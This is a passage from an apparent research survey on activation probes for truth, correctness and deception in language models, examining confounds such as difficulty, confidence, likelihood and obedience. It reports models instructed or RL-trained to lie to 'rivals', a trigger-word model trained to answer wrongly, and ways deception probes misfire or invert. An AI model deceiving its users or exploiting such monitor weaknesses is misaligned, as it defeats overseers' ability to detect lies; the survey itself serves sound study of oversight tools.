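| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | −0.19 |

The decline is clear in the Llama and OLMo models and slight or absent in Gemma. A probe that starts near chance can't get much worse, so a stable score doesn't necessarily mean that a probe is robust. Haller and colleagues therefore compared model sizes without the smallest Llama model, whose AUROC was only 0.59 on the original statements.

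These results don't settle whether truth probes track likelihood. Haller and colleagues measured average perplexity over true and false statements together. A probe can score well by tracking likelihood only if the true statements are more likely than the false ones, and they neither reported that difference nor matched the statements to remove it. Typing errors might obscure the difference, which would lower the score of a probe that relied on it. But they might just as well stop the model from recognising the city or person in the statement, which would leave less information about truth in the activations for any probe to find.

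Two results favour the second explanation. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, yet it reduced the probes' AUROC more than the other changes did. In most of these models P(True) also declined, so the model's own verdicts became less reliable too. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the activation probes' AUROC, although P(True) got worse. The activations therefore still separated true from false negated statements, provided the probe was trained on negated statements. Haller and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found lay in the trained probes and not in the model's representation of truth.

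They also tried to rule out the possibility that the model didn't know the answers, by keeping only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The decline was no less steep on these questions, where the slope for a non-linear probe was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on the full set. But the model had answered the questions in their original wording. It may have been unable to answer them once they were full of typing errors, so this control doesn't show that the model still knew the answers when the probes failed.

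Fluency poorly predicts how well the probe works on different subjects. College mathematics questions had an average perplexity of 6.5, compared with 15.4 for marketing questions, so the mathematics text was more likely. But the non-linear probe's AUROC was 0.52 in mathematics and 0.91 in marketing. The model answered 33% of the mathematics questions and 90% of the marketing questions correctly.

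## Do correctness probes track confidence or task difficulty?

A correctness probe predicts whether a model's answer is right. Researchers have the model answer many questions, mark the answers against a key, and train the probe on activations from the question or the answer. Ruling out that the probe tracks task performance is harder here than with ready-made statements, because the labels record how well the model did. A probe that detects hard questions can predict errors without evaluating any answer, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction did on trivia questions.

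### How much of the score comes from difficulty?

Suppose a set contains equal numbers of easy questions, which a model answers correctly 90% of the time, and hard questions, which it answers correctly 10% of the time. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every attempt at a question the same score, with higher scores for easier questions. In 81% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both questions are equally hard, and the tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the probe can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

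*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates the two kinds of comparison. Let $A_{\text{same}}$ be the chance that a score ranks a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the chance when the answers belong to different questions. If $N_{\text{same}}$ and $N_{\text{diff}}$ are the numbers of such pairs, the usual pooled AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}.$$

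Pairs of right and wrong attempts from different questions nearly always outnumber pairs from the same question. With 100 questions and ten attempts at each, half of them right, there are 247,500 pairs across questions and 2,500 within them. In the data for *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), 99% of pairs were across questions. The paper tested the logit gap, among other scores, which measures how far the model's top next token leads the runner-up. Its AUROC averaged 0.801 across questions but only 0.583 within them. The pooled AUROC, 0.799, doesn't show this difference, so the paper also reports the within-question AUROC. It treats the difference between the pooled and within-question figures as the part of the score that comes from ranking questions.

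Different models tend to fail on the same questions, so comparing models is another way to estimate the role of difficulty. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from a different model's activations. These probes did as well as probes on the model's own activations for two of three models on factual questions, and for every model in mathematics. The paper then kept only the questions on which the two models differed in correctness, so that detecting shared difficulty no longer helped. On these, probes on the model's own activations had a modest but statistically significant advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics. Much of what a correctness probe detects when tested on all questions is therefore probably how difficult the question is for models in general.

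### Recall or truth?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes can detect errors a model makes because it has no relevant knowledge, but mostly miss errors it makes by misapplying knowledge it has. The paper calls the first kind unassociated hallucinations. For example, a model asked where an obscure person was born may name a plausible city with no connection to that person. The second kind are associated hallucinations, such as answering "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, which a model may do because the two names often appear together.

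In the experiments, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much this changed the model's output probabilities. The change should be large if the model was recalling something about the person, and small if it was guessing a common first name. They counted an error as associated if its change was larger than the average for correct answers. For LLaMA, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

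They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, and tested it on 200 of each. They also tried two scores that don't use activations: the probability of the answer, and the person's popularity, measured by monthly views of their Wikipedia page. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
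| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone identify unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, because these errors mostly concern obscure people. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors made up about 1% of errors about obscure people but 29% of errors about famous people, whom users are more likely to ask about.

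Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Correct answers and associated errors looked alike at every stage they examined. Corrupting the activations at the person's name or at the last token strongly changed the output for both. This evidence is independent of the attention block used to sort the errors. By layer 25, the last-token activations for different people had also spread equally far apart in both groups, while those for unassociated errors stayed closer together. The same overlap hampered fine-tuning LLaMA to refuse questions. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

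The comparison for associated errors is nearly performance-matched. Probability and popularity both score about 0.5, and the labels come from Wikidata, not from the model. The best probe still reaches 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), so it must use something besides those two variables, which could be a weak signal of truth. However, the groups still differ in how much the answer depends on the person's name. Every associated error lies above the average change for correct answers, while many correct answers lie below it. A probe that measured only the strength of recall could therefore separate some of them by treating unusually strong recall as a sign of error. Choosing correct answers with the same range of changes would remove this difference.

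Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used a similar block to find out what the probe's verdicts depend on. In 12 models, they cut attention from the key words of a question to everything after them. The verdicts that flipped tended to concern popular subjects and questions that the models answered accurately. Other verdicts barely changed, even when Luo and colleagues deleted the question and gave the model only its own answer. These tended to concern obscure subjects. They can't depend on whether the answer fits the question, but they may depend on how typical or how assured the answer looks.

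### Does a probe add anything to confidence?

The probability that a model assigns to its own answer is available without training a probe, so a correctness probe should at least outperform it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared the two on 500 trivia questions, measuring confidence as the probability of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length.

| Model | Parameters | Probe | Confidence |
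|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence predicts correctness better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, but the figures in its results differ by 0.101. The comparison also puts the probe at a disadvantage, because confidence covered the whole answer while the probe used activations from no later than the answer's fifth position, and 500 questions are few for training a classifier. The experiment therefore shows that confidence is a strong baseline, but it doesn't show that activations contain less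 information about correctness.

In some models the probe did best before the answer began. For Pythia-1.4B, its AUROC was 0.663 at the end of the prompt and 0.580 four tokens into the answer. Qwen2.5-7B showed a smaller drop, from 0.630 to 0.601, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing seven models. At the end of the prompt the model has not started its answer, so the probe must be predicting from the question, or from how ready the model is to answer it. Roy and colleagues see this early prediction as the probe's practical advantage, because it can flag a risky question before the model replies.

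Early work found that probes were more accurate than the models' outputs, and some researchers took this to mean that models output statements they internally represent as false. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small models by the standards of the time. With GPT-J, the probe was right on 62.5% of general yes-or-no questions, against 61.8% for the model's output. The figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on true and false factual claims.

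Liu and colleagues traced much of the probe's advantage to calibration. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. The models often gave a wrong answer high probability where the probe was unsure, and the probe gained by being right slightly more often in these cases. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare, except on the factual claims. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the output's raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, so each contained information the other lacked.

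The probes also had an unfair advantage because they learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models had only a prompt. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three datasets. Better calibration can also raise accuracy without improving how well a model ranks true claims above false ones. A model that leans towards "true" for every claim will be right about half the time, even if it gives the true claims slightly higher probabilities. Moving the threshold would raise its accuracy but leave its AUROC unchanged. Roy and colleagues measured AUROC, which may be one reason confidence does better in their comparison.

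When a probe merely equals confidence, the two may contain the same information or different information of equal value. Combining them helps to distinguish these cases. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, assuming normal distributions with equal spread. If the probe and confidence each score 0.75 and their noise is independent, adding them gives

$$d' = 0.95 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.35, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.35}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.83.$$

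If the probe only recomputes confidence, the sum still scores 0.75.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this kind of test with a stronger baseline that combined several kinds of information from the model's output. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Most of what the activations could predict was therefore already available from the output. On written reasoning, a probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for a baseline that used only the text. That probe was a small transformer that used activations from every step, so it could do more than a linear probe. Adding its score to the text baseline improved the baseline slightly.

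A probe that adds no information beyond the model's confidence may still detect what the model believes, but it doesn't help catch confident errors.

### Errors the model is sure of

The best evidence that probes detect more than confidence comes from these confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sampled eight answers to each financial question and selected the questions on which all eight agreed. On these, a linear probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best single output measure reached 0.55 to 0.63. On the FinQA dataset, the probe also beat a trained combination of output measures by 0.11 to 0.16. Its advantage was largest when the model picked the correct figures but applied the wrong operation, and when it got the sign wrong.

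This comparison nearly matches confidence, but it can't match difficulty as measured by repeated attempts. If all eight attempts give the same answer, the measured difficulty is 0 when that answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so difficulty and correctness are the same variable. The probe may be detecting types of question that make a particular mistake likely, such as reversing the order of a subtraction. Researchers could test this by measuring difficulty on other models, or by giving the model both a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

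*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes outperformed measures based on the model's output on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, but not on ordinary questions. It recorded activations after true and false answers to each of the benchmark's 817 questions. In the four models where it compared the two approaches, probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and output-based measures scored 0.44 to 0.64. The output-based measures included P(True), in which the model itself judges the answer, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. On three other datasets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as a classifier using activations.

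A detector of belief should score misconceptions high. Cho and colleagues' probes scored them low even though the outputs often favoured them, so the probes must have used something not evident in the outputs, though it is less clear what. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because a length-only classifier reached just 0.54. The probe still scored 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen, but it may have been detecting denials. True answers to questions about misconceptions often deny something ("Nothing happens"), and paraphrasing them preserves the denial. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank false answers above true ones, whereas a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. At least part of what the TruthfulQA probe learned was therefore specific to its training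 data.

Confident errors may also differ in how much information the model's training text contains about them. Writers often debunk popular misconceptions, so the text contains both the myth and its correction, but it doesn't contain corrections to a model's wrong guesses about the name of someone's father. This could explain why Cho and colleagues' probes did so much better on associated errors than Cheang and colleagues' probes, although the studies also differ in whether the model wrote the answers itself.

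*Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a probe with a judge model's probability of answering "yes" at each of the five difficulty levels of the mathematics benchmark MATH. The probe outperformed this probability at every level in all three models, by 0.021 to 0.188, so its advantage did not depend on easy problems. But the levels are the benchmark's own labels, and Gjølbye and colleagues found that these only loosely match difficulty measured on models. Each level still includes both easy and hard problems for a given model, and the probe could be ranking them by that difficulty.

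### Two attempts at the same problem

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, did this with six diffusion language models that write code. These models fill in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. An attempt counted as correct if the program passed its tests. They kept only problems with both passing and failing attempts and took the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. They then tested this direction on other problems, ranking each attempt only against others at the same problem. At the best layer, the AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models.

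A probe with no information except difficulty would score 0.5 here, so these probes must detect something about the attempt. Confidence is the obvious candidate. In follow-up experiments, Miglani and colleagues compared the two directly in the diffusion model DiffuCoder and in Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right:

| Model | Problems | Attempts | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
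| DiffuCoder | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 |

The DiffuCoder figure for confidence is uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives 0.838 for token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, and 0.798 for a score computed with the whole program masked. The table gives 0.798 for token entropy and leaves the other score blank.

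The data are too few to show whether the probe, at 0.842, is better than confidence, at 0.838. Five attempts at a problem give four or six pairs of one passing and one failing attempt. Reversing the ranking of one pair in one of the 19 problems would change the average by about 0.013 or 0.009 respectively, which is more than the gap of 0.004. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the scores they report, which tends to inflate the probe's result. They draw no conclusions about statistical significance and say only that the probe has no consistent advantage.

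This design meets two of the three conditions for a valid comparison. There is good reason to think that confidence and correctness can vary separately, and the labels come from program tests. But the passing and failing attempts were not matched for confidence, which alone separates them about as well as the probe does. The experiment therefore rules out difficulty as the explanation, but not confidence. A stricter test would use only pairs of attempts in which the model was equally confident.

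Miglani and colleagues tested whether the probe was responding to programming style. They made small edits to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared edits that made the program fail with edits of the same type that did not. DiffuCoder's probe scored 0.670 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. These programs are almost identical in style, so the probe evidently detects small differences that affect whether the code works. However, an edit that breaks a program may also make its text less likely, and the paper compares the probe with confidence only on model-generated programs.

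Planting errors in earlier steps separates probes from confidence more clearly. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. In five model variants, a linear probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best measure of output uncertainty stayed below 0.70. The probe also scored above 0.91 on types of error left out of its training, so it wasn't just recognising familiar ones. Difficulty can't explain this result, because both versions come from the same problem, and confidence explains little of it.

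The same probe could not predict whether the planted error would make the model's final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). Goel and colleagues had trained it to detect the planted error, so a probe trained on final answers might do better. Still, the result shows that a probe can detect a mistake in the text almost perfectly without being able to predict whether the model's final answer will be wrong.

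### Truth probes on harder statements

Difficulty can weaken a probe even when it isn't confounded with truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built sets of true and false statements that take more and more steps to check. The simplest say which country a city is in. Harder ones require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A separate series uses equations with one, two or three operations. Within each set, true and false statements need the same number of steps, so a probe that detected only the number of steps would score at chance (0.5).

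In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes separated simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts almost perfectly. For counting among five cities, a probe trained on that task scored only 0.82, and one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Scores began to fall with lists of three. Similarly, a probe worked well on arithmetic equations with one operation, but one trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

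Poulis and colleagues argue that the 0.82 shows the model can do the five-city task, so the poor transfer must come from a change in the truth direction. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often the model itself judges the statements correctly. The model may not have finished counting by the end of the sentence, in which case its activations would contain less information about truth. The harder statements are also longer. The study therefore shows where truth probes become unreliable, but not how much of the decline reflects the model's own performance.

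Asking the model whether the statement was correct also changed the results. The truth direction for simple facts was then almost at right angles to the one found without a question, and probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly when the model just read the statements, but scored 0.96 on average when the model was asked to judge them. With the question, the activations come from the point where the model is about to answer. The shared direction may therefore represent the coming "yes" or "no", which matches the truth only when the model judges the statement correctly.

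## What do deception probes respond to besides deception?

A deception probe needs training examples of deception. Models rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers usually tell them to. The standard method is the instruction pair, which puts the same factual sentence, without its last five tokens, after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive. No training example contains a complete lie, so the label shows only which instruction the model received.

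Besides any intention to deceive, the honest and deceptive versions of a contrast pair differ in persona, vocabulary, obedience and how predictable the reply is. Every token of the reply can attend to the word "honest" or "deceptive" in the prompt. After an instruction to deceive, a plain fact looks like the start of a disobedient reply.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how far the instruction can differ from actual lying. Suppose both instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate $d_h$ when told to be honest and $d_d$ when told to deceive. The label "told to deceive" then agrees with "lied" on a share

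$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of the trials. A model that never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one gives 80% agreement. In a control, Jayabahu inserted replies that avoided answering the question, so none of them could be a lie, and probes still separated the two instructions.

Even so, these probes transfer well to some realistic lies. As Jayabahu notes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception, in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. With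 the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

### The wording of the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of the facts.

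The second half of that inference is well supported, since changing the facts hardly mattered. The first half is weaker, because changing the instruction would matter just as much if a probe detected the persona or simply the instruction's vocabulary. The result shows that the probe responds to the instruction, but not which property of the instruction it responds to.

Probes detect deception better when the instructions used to train them match the kind of deception being tested. On a set of questions from the MASK benchmark, where a prompt pressures the model to contradict facts it knows, the default probe scored 0.374 and a probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average rose from 0.689 to 0.797 when Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of their specialised probes for each dataset. They chose the probes using the test scores,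 which biases the average upward, and they present 0.797 as a ceiling. The single probe they chose using separate validation data averaged 0.721.

There is better evidence that being told to deceive and choosing to deceive have something in common. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and had a judge model label the replies. The direction from these replies had a cosine with the direction from instructed deception of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance is about 0.011. A probe trained at the last token of the instructed prompts, before the model replied, scored 0.918 on the spontaneous replies. The scenarios that produced those replies didn't tell the model to deceive, so the probe can't have been detecting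 the instruction itself.

Transfer in the other direction, from spontaneous to instructed deception, was nearly perfect, at 0.999. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general, or that the judge's noisier labels discourage the probe from relying on features of one setting. Both explanations fit the idea that instructed examples give a probe easier things to learn. But honest and deceptive spontaneous replies also differ in what they state, and the study does not match them on likelihood, so the shared direction could still include a performance confound. A probe trained and tested at the end of the spontaneous prompts scored only 0.604, which suggests that most of the usable signal arises while the model is replying.

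### False statements that deceive nobody

A probe that detects an intention to mislead should not respond when a model says something false that nobody is meant to believe. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, using two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained on instruction pairs, and the other on role-play stories in which a character has a reason to lie. In one test, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student with late homework, and recites a line supplied by the prompt about a grandmother's urgent surgery. In others, the model is openly sarcastic or plays a game called Wrong Answers Only.

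Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these replies as deceptive. Low likelihood probably doesn't explain this, at least for the recited line. Text copied from the prompt is highly predictable, so a probe that responded to unlikely text would have scored the line as honest. The role-play and the false content are more plausible causes. False content alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the rates stayed below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased made-up excuses of the same kind.

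The results for personas are harder to interpret. The probes also flagged less than 36% of the replies when the model played an alien newly arrived on Earth, but in Gupta and colleagues' example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of these replies were true. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%. A badly placed threshold could inflate all of these false positive rates, but it couldn't make the instruction-pair probe flag nearly every sarcastic reply and almost none of the peasant's.

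### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

Within the fiction, the peasant believes what he says, so Gupta and colleagues count a flag on his reply as a false alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues would count it as a success, because they define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, even when the statement suits the character it is playing. The default belief is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They use this definition because the user reads the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a character. No probe can satisfy both definitions, and which one to use depends on what the monitor is for.

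Their dataset has 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gives 8,916 responses. One author checked the responses by hand. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly in all five samples, so the models probably knew the answers.

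In this form the dataset is nearly useless for telling what a probe detects, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. The true answer also has the higher mean log-likelihood in 83% of the pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. For example, a conspiracy theorist says in one answer that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood. The prompt no longer predicts the label, but the true answer is now less likely than the false one and breaks character.

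Three smaller tests each set truth against one confound:

- For likelihood, the model sees a series of questions answered wrongly under a rule that awards points for wrong answers. By the final question the false answer is more likely than the true one in every pair.
- For persona belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt adds that her reply may or may not reflect this.
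- For instruction compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". Other items swap the brackets, so their shape doesn't give the answer away.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The Marks/Bürger truth probe is built from plain and negated facts. The DolusChat probe is built from about 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies, paired by prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney and colleagues designed, reads the model's activation as it answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied.

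| Probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Goldowsky-Dill instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Retrained | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

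The truth probe ranks true answers above false ones almost perfectly when the false ones are more likely (0.982), but almost perfectly backwards when the false ones obey the instruction (0.070). Obeying a format probably also affects likelihood, but that can't be the main reason for the reversal, since the probe still ranks true answers higher when the false ones are more likely. A researcher who had checked only for likelihood would have missed this problem.

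The instruction-pair probe fails on both likelihood and compliance. Its likelihood score of 0.399 is not far below chance, and the rule in that test rewards false answers, so the probe may be responding to what the prompt encourages rather than to how probable the text is. Its compliance score is low on all three models (0.170 on Llama, 0.074 on Gemma 3 and 0.285 on Gemma 4). Compliance could also explain why Natarajan and colleagues' default probe fell below chance on MASK, though nobody has tested this directly. In the training pairs, a factual reply follows the honest instruction and disobeys the deceptive one, but MASK pressures the model to lie, so lying is the obedient answer.

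The study's cleanest comparison is for the Did-You-Lie probe. Von Klinski and colleagues changed only the system prompt, keeping the answers and labels the same. The probe's AUROC was 0.328 when both answers followed the persona prompt and 0.991 when both followed the helpful-assistant prompt. Something about how the answer fits the prompt therefore reverses the probe's ranking. On Gemma 4, though, the same method scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests and still only 0.171 with the persona prompt, so some further confound must be responsible there.

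Each of these small tests has between 200 and 400 answers built on a narrow template, and in such uniform data even a slight but consistent shift can push an AUROC close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.070 shows the direction in which compliance shifts the probe's scores on that test, but not how large the shift would be in varied conversations. The results also depend on the model. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on compliance with Llama and 0.989 with Gemma 3.

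### The retrained probe

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on plain and negated facts in chat format, plus "forced-opposite" questions. In these questions, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks, for example, whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. The model gives the obedient false answer a probability of more than 99%. The true answer is therefore disobedient and unlikely in these examples, but mostly obedient and likely in the rest of the training set. Adding the forced-opposite questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, and the score with both answers under the persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976.

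The three perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forced-opposite question tests the same thing as the compliance test. In both, the false answer follows the instruction and the true answer violates it, so a probe trained on one should pass the other, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Passing shows that the activations contain a truth signal separable from obedience, and that training can find it when the data separate the two. It doesn't show whether the probe responds to other confounds that nobody thought to reverse.

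The persona results are stronger evidence because the training data contained no personas. The shared persona prompt reverses the same two confounds as the forced-opposite questions, so a probe that had only learned to favor disobedient answers could do well on it. But that probe would fail under the assistant prompt, where the true answer is the obedient one. The retrained probe scored 0.978 there, so it seems not to rely on whether an answer is obedient. It performs worst on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3, with both answers under the persona prompt, its AUROC averaged 0.900 but was 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

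As intended, the probe detects statements that are false by the assistant's standards, regardless of who makes them or why. It would presumably also flag an actor reciting a false line, so it is a better truth probe rather than a detector of the intention to deceive.

### When the true answer is also the prescribed one

Jayabahu uses a simple game to show how a probe fails to separate truth from obedience. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial so that no letter always stands for the same answer.

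Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the bit on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In all of them the true answer is also the answer that the game prescribes. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would have identical training labels, so they are the same probe. With rivals the two labels are opposites, and therefore

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

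Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations averaged 0.006 on rival conversations, over three training runs. Scored against the prescribed answer instead of the truth, the same probe would average 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them, and the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

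Jayabahu acknowledges the limits of the second probe's 1.000 score. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that survives in the activations rather than something the model worked out. The second probe also had about 700 training examples, compared with 350 for the first, and nobody has run the comparison with equal numbers. It also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving rivals, which a company won't have if it has never caught its model lying.

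A variant of the game partly addresses the first worry. Its prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for computing the bit from them. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computes the bit rather than copying it from the prompt. However, reinforcement learning did not teach any of Jayabahu's models to deceive only rivals in this variant, so the original result still rests on prompts that state the bit.

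Low scores can also come from retraining the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and scored each version with both a probe retrained for that version and one fixed probe. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same trials, though both scored perfectly on allies. That wording seems to reverse the model's representation of truth when measured with the retrained probe, but to change it very little when measured with the fixed one.

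Difficulty can't explain the inversion, because the model followed the rules of the game on virtually every trial, with allies and rivals alike. Likelihood could, because the answer the rules prescribe is also the one the model is most likely to give. The game separates truth from the prescribed answer and from the most likely answer, but it doesn't separate those two from each other.

### Equally wrong, with and without knowledge

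A lie is usually a wrong answer, so a probe that detects wrong answers will flag both lies and honest mistakes. One control is a speaker that makes the same errors without knowing better. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) includes this control. One model learned to answer questions correctly, except after a trigger word, when it had to answer wrongly. A second, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. After the trigger, both models give the same wrong answers, so their task performance is equal, but they should differ in whether they know the truth. Of these studies, *Rift* comes closest to the design consciousness researchers use.

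Nyoma's measure is a single number and not a trained probe. Stack the activations of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is the share left over after the first eight:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

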